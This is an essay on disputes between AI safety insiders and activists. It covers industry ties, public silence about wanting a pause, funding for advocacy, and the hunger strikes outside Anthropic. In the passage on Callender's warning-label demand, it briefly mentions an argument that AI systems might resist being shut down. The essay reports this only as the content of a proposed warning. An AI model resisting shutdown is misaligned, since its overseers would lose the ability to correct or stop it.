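Activists say insiders have a conflict of interest. Elmore thinks people who rely on the industry for pay or access come to share its assumptions, such as the belief that the best way to make AI safe is to cooperate with companies to study their models.

Some insiders share the concern. Three of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* thought the field was too cozy with the big AI companies. The write-up adds that safety researchers may want their own employer to win the race, and that contracts limit what they can say about the company, in some cases for life. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, as saying that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something was going wrong.

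A commenter on the survey recalled hearing that every academic at one international meeting on AI safety had signed, but nobody with a purely corporate affiliation had. This is hearsay, but it is what one would expect if employment discouraged people from speaking. The commenter wanted companies to let safety researchers sell their shares, because someone who has to give them up or donate them could lose 85% of their wealth. Jacob Coxon had already left Anthropic when he gave the warning that brought PauseAI UK so many supporters. Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he said both put beating each other and foreign competitors ahead of safety.

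These ties also damage the field's reputation directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the industry's political action committees accuse the AI safety community of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, which received early investment from people in the movement. Lobbyists can repeat that accusation to any Senate aide, and it doesn't depend on anything protesters did. An insider concerned about guilt by association has at least as much reason to worry about Anthropic as about PauseAI.

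Insiders can answer that a conflict of interest is a reason to check what someone says, not to assume it is false. A field that excluded everyone with ties to the companies would lose most of the people who know how the newest systems work. Many company employees also signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI research, which people who cared only about their shares would not have done, although the letter did not ask them to give anything up immediately.

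In the online thread *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo thought the two camps disagreed much more about "vibes and culture" than about substance, since he too wanted AI development to go more slowly. He pointed out that safety researchers who pay for ChatGPT bring OpenAI a negligible amount of money. But activists mostly object to more significant ties, namely early investments in Anthropic and careers spent there.

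### Silence and secrecy

Ngo was more critical of insiders in the survey. He said outsiders struggle to tell AI safety from a bid for power, as part of a complaint that the field put fundraising and back-room deals ahead of its public image. Others complained that the movement put people off with weird or extreme views, or that it should not have called for a pause, so the survey does not show that experts as a whole sided with the activists. One reader observed that the list of mistakes came in two halves, each made up of complaints about the other. A commenter on a companion report, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, thought the interviewees were culturally close to Open Philanthropy. If so, even the people who called the field insular came from a narrow part of it.

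The head of a small American lobbying group wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some groups worried about catastrophic risk try hard to look like mainstream think tanks with broad interests. He argued that politicians who believe this have no reason to call such a group in an AI emergency, while those who aren't fooled have a reason not to trust it. This is a good argument, but it doesn't apply to think tanks that really do have broad interests.

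Silence can also make the people who do speak look fringe. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe, two advocates of a halt to AGI, complained that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would stop but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. As a result, people kept telling the pair that most of the field disagreed with them. Suppose 40 of 100 experts want a halt but only 5 say so. A legislator will think only one expert in twenty wants a halt, and the five will look like cranks partly because the other 35 are protecting their own credibility.

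Leahy and Gabe called such silence lying, which was the weakest part of their case. One commenter replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't conceal their preference elsewhere. By that standard, an insider who lobbies for outside testing deceives nobody if they admit, when an aide asks, that they want a pause. Another commenter wondered whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams believed everything should stop, and feared that activists would start to treat honest disagreement as dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe had talked to many such people but gave no count, so the size of the silent group is unknown.

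Insiders once had a better reason to keep quiet, since publicity might start a race. Transformer notes that Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought the danger to a wide audience, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But that race is now well under way, and the companies advertise how powerful they expect AI to become. Confidentiality still makes sense for an unpatched security flaw or a private conversation with a minister, but much less for a person's opinion of how dangerous AI is.

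### Money and staff for public advocacy

The same lobbyist tried to measure how far the field neglects advocacy. He went through the websites of American organisations working on AI governance and classified their staff by job title. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Allowing for researchers who do some advocacy brought the ratio down to just under three to one.

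He thought this was the wrong way round because research helps only when somebody uses it. One surveyor is a great help to a thousand builders, but a crew of five surveyors and one carpenter will finish few houses. His own group had ten staff, and most of AI safety's institutional donors had turned it down, so he had a stake in the conclusion. He also kept the list of names private, partly because some organisations value discretion, so the count is hard to check.

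The analogy leaves out that advocates need something to advocate. If results were proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the number of advocates, an even split of the same 258 people would be best, and the actual split would achieve about 68% as much. On this simple model, the imbalance is wasteful but not disastrous. The count is also weak evidence about protest, because most of the job titles he classed as advocacy, such as government relations associate and communications director, belong to the inside game. Insiders seem to have neglected their own kind of persuasion too.

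Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) give a more dramatic figure in *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?*, a Social Change Lab report, which says that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. This shows how badly companies can outspend campaigners, but it is poor evidence that cautious insiders are depriving campaigners of funds, because nearly all of the other 99.9% was never available to charities. The share of AI safety donations that goes to public advocacy would be a better measure.

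Money does not create a movement by itself. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a writer from the same lab, lists resources as one of five things a movement needs, along with grievances, trigger events, leaders who can tell a compelling story, and political opportunities. When the article was written, AI had not had its trigger event and most people were enjoying their new chatbots. A donor who declined to pay for marches then may simply have judged that few people would come. But organisers need funding before a trigger event if they are to be ready for it.

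Donors disagree about what evidence to ask for. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the field avoids most things without "absolute concrete proof" that they will work. An untried tactic can't meet that standard, and it will stay untried if nobody funds it. In a dispute over the value of PauseAI US, Elmore said effective altruists wrongly saw her group as a long shot that fails unless it wins a full international pause. She said its strategy "works at all doses". Her critic agreed that building a large movement would be a success even without a pause, but asked what the group had achieved so far and how much that had cost. The critic also asked why she was so confident if she had no numbers.

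Prospective donors can fairly ask this question. A group whose strategy works on a small scale should be able to point to small results, such as new sponsors for a bill or members who keep writing to their representatives. It is equally fair to ask researchers. The lobbyist suggested that they ask themselves which officials they had spoken to that month and whether any had changed their mind or promised to act. Donors fund many policy papers that would fail that test.

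### Whether quiet conduct looks insincere

When someone says that AI may kill everyone but spends the week writing memos, people may doubt that they mean it. Elmore applied this to jobs, arguing that most people don't find it natural to help build a dangerous technology in order to protect others from it, so they suspect that safety staff are insincere or want regulation that suits their employer.

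A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post cited Altman's appearance before the Senate in May 2023 as an example. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to human existence, then moved on to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, told the senators that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Pressed again, Altman spoke of causing significant harm to the world. The commenter thought such mismatches explain why critics dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, and said that Leahy, whatever one thinks of his pessimism, at least acts the way people would expect if he believed what he says.

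It happened again in November 2026. Anthropic told investors that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. Then, before the company sold shares to the public, prominent supporters of faster AI development joined others in a statement that attacked Anthropic as disingenuous about safety (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*).

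But calm behaviour has other explanations. An epidemiologist who fears a pandemic keeps working in the laboratory because she is useful there. An insider may think the danger is ten years away, or put it at 5%, or believe that a testing rule will reduce it more than a march would. Dramatic behaviour can also show only that someone sincerely believes a claim, not that the claim is true. Insiders who want to show that they mean what they say can do so without a hunger strike, by resigning, as Coxon did, or by publishing their estimate of the risk under their own name.

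### The hunger strikes outside Anthropic

Guido Reichstadter acted on the sincerity argument. On 1 September 2025 he put a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters and began a hunger strike, living on vitamins and electrolytes. "Let us act as if this emergency is real," he wrote. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported three men on hunger strike over AI that month, including Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, outside Google DeepMind.

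People in the safety community mostly debated whether the hunger strike could work. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasoned that a hunger strike has to attract public attention or coerce its target. The commenter ruled out coercion and expected attention only from people who already agreed. Another thought such strikes work when the target has a duty of care, as a prison has towards a prisoner. One critic reported the post to the forum's moderators, fearing it would encourage others to harm themselves. A more sympathetic user said effective altruists were far too quick to call hunger strikes useless, and put the chance that large nonviolent protests work at about 90%, though that estimate hardly applies to a protest by one man.

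The forecast about coercion was right, but the one about attention was wrong. UnHerd reports that neither company responded before Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. Business Insider, The Verge and others did cover the strikes. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, Trazzi also lists The Telegraph and Sky News, and says that DeepMind employees gave him internal support. He later organised Stop the AI Race. The publicity may have helped, though he might have organised its marches anyway.

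Elliot Callender began the next hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police had arrested demonstrators at the same building four days earlier, the day the company's shares went on sale. Sky Parker joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with Callender around a table of empty plates.

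Callender listed eight conditions and said any one of them would end his strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

| Who or what could meet it | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product |
| Anthropic | Halt all AI research and training, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty |
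| Governments | Ratify a treaty that halts AI research and training |
| California or the federal government | Use executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement |
| Callender | Decide that his time would be better spent on something else |
| Researchers | Produce a credible new theory of how agents make decisions |
| Events | Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours |
| His health | It deteriorates past limits he has set |

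The demand for a warning is less extreme than it sounds, though the other demand on Anthropic would have ended its business. Anthropic had already told prospective shareholders that AI could end humanity, and Callender wanted it to tell its customers too. But the warning also had to explain a technical argument about why AI systems with very different goals might all resist being shut down, which would be hard to fit on a label.

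The press did not always convey his message accurately. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes him as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go 40 days or more, which reads as a warning to the company. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) reported almost the reverse, that he did not want to go on that long, to spare Anthropic the bad publicity.

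InternetUA also reports Callender's claim that several Anthropic employees stopped to talk and were sympathetic, as were people he took to be from the investment firm a16z. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a16z, describes warnings about AI as propaganda, so some of this sympathy was probably ordinary kindness towards a hungry 22-year-old. No Anthropic employee or safety researcher appears to have commented on the strike under their own name. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. By 5 December no news outlet had reported an end to the strike.

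In December, Pho described a gap between the movement's urgency and its methods. Activists can read that gap as evidence that insiders don't really believe their own warnings, or that they care too much about their reputations. But the same gap would exist if thousands of people were sincerely terrified of AI and thought that fasting outside an office would not help.

### Extreme risks and extreme tactics

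A person who believes that AI may soon kill everyone can easily feel that only an extreme response would be proportionate. The mistake in this is easiest to see in a formula. Let S be what is at stake, d the amount by which a tactic lowers the chance of catastrophe, and C the cost to the people who carry it out. The tactic's value is:

S × d − C

If d is above zero, a very large S can justify a very large C, including damage to one's own health. If d is zero, no stake is large enough to make the tactic worthwhile. If d is below zero, because the tactic discredits the cause or exhausts people it needs, a larger stake makes the tactic worse.

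Suppose a hunger strike has a 5% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the strike causes 5 extra deaths on average. If it would kill eight billion, the strike causes 40,000. Becoming more frightened of the catastrophe is therefore no evidence about whether the strike is more likely to lower the risk or raise it.

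A defender of Leahy and Gabe argued that AI was unlike other causes because everyone's survival was at stake. An animal advocate replied that you still use whichever strategy is most likely to achieve the goal. The same principle applies to insiders, since high stakes do not make a policy paper useful or show that joining an AI company reduces the danger.

Defenders of a hunger strike need to explain how it would lower the risk. One supporter of the 2025 strike argued on LessWrong that because many Anthropic employees care about safety, a starving man at the entrance might start arguments inside the company that he could not start at a more reckless one. This is plausible, but by late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was already asking for laws to slow AI down. The employees most likely to be moved were probably the ones who had signed the July letter, so the strike would have to change their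 actions rather than their opinions.

Defenders of a hunger strike also have to compare it with other things the striker could do. The post *Action is better than inaction* told the 2025 strikers to think harder about how their tactic would work. A reply said that critics who want the strikers to do something else should name it and explain why these particular people are better suited to it. The reply is right that critics should offer an alternative, but a striker who may damage his health should make the comparison first. Callender had partly accepted this by promising to stop if he found a better use of his time. He had also been asking Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom's office and request a special legislative session on recursive self-improvement, which takes a caller a few minutes and poses no health risk.
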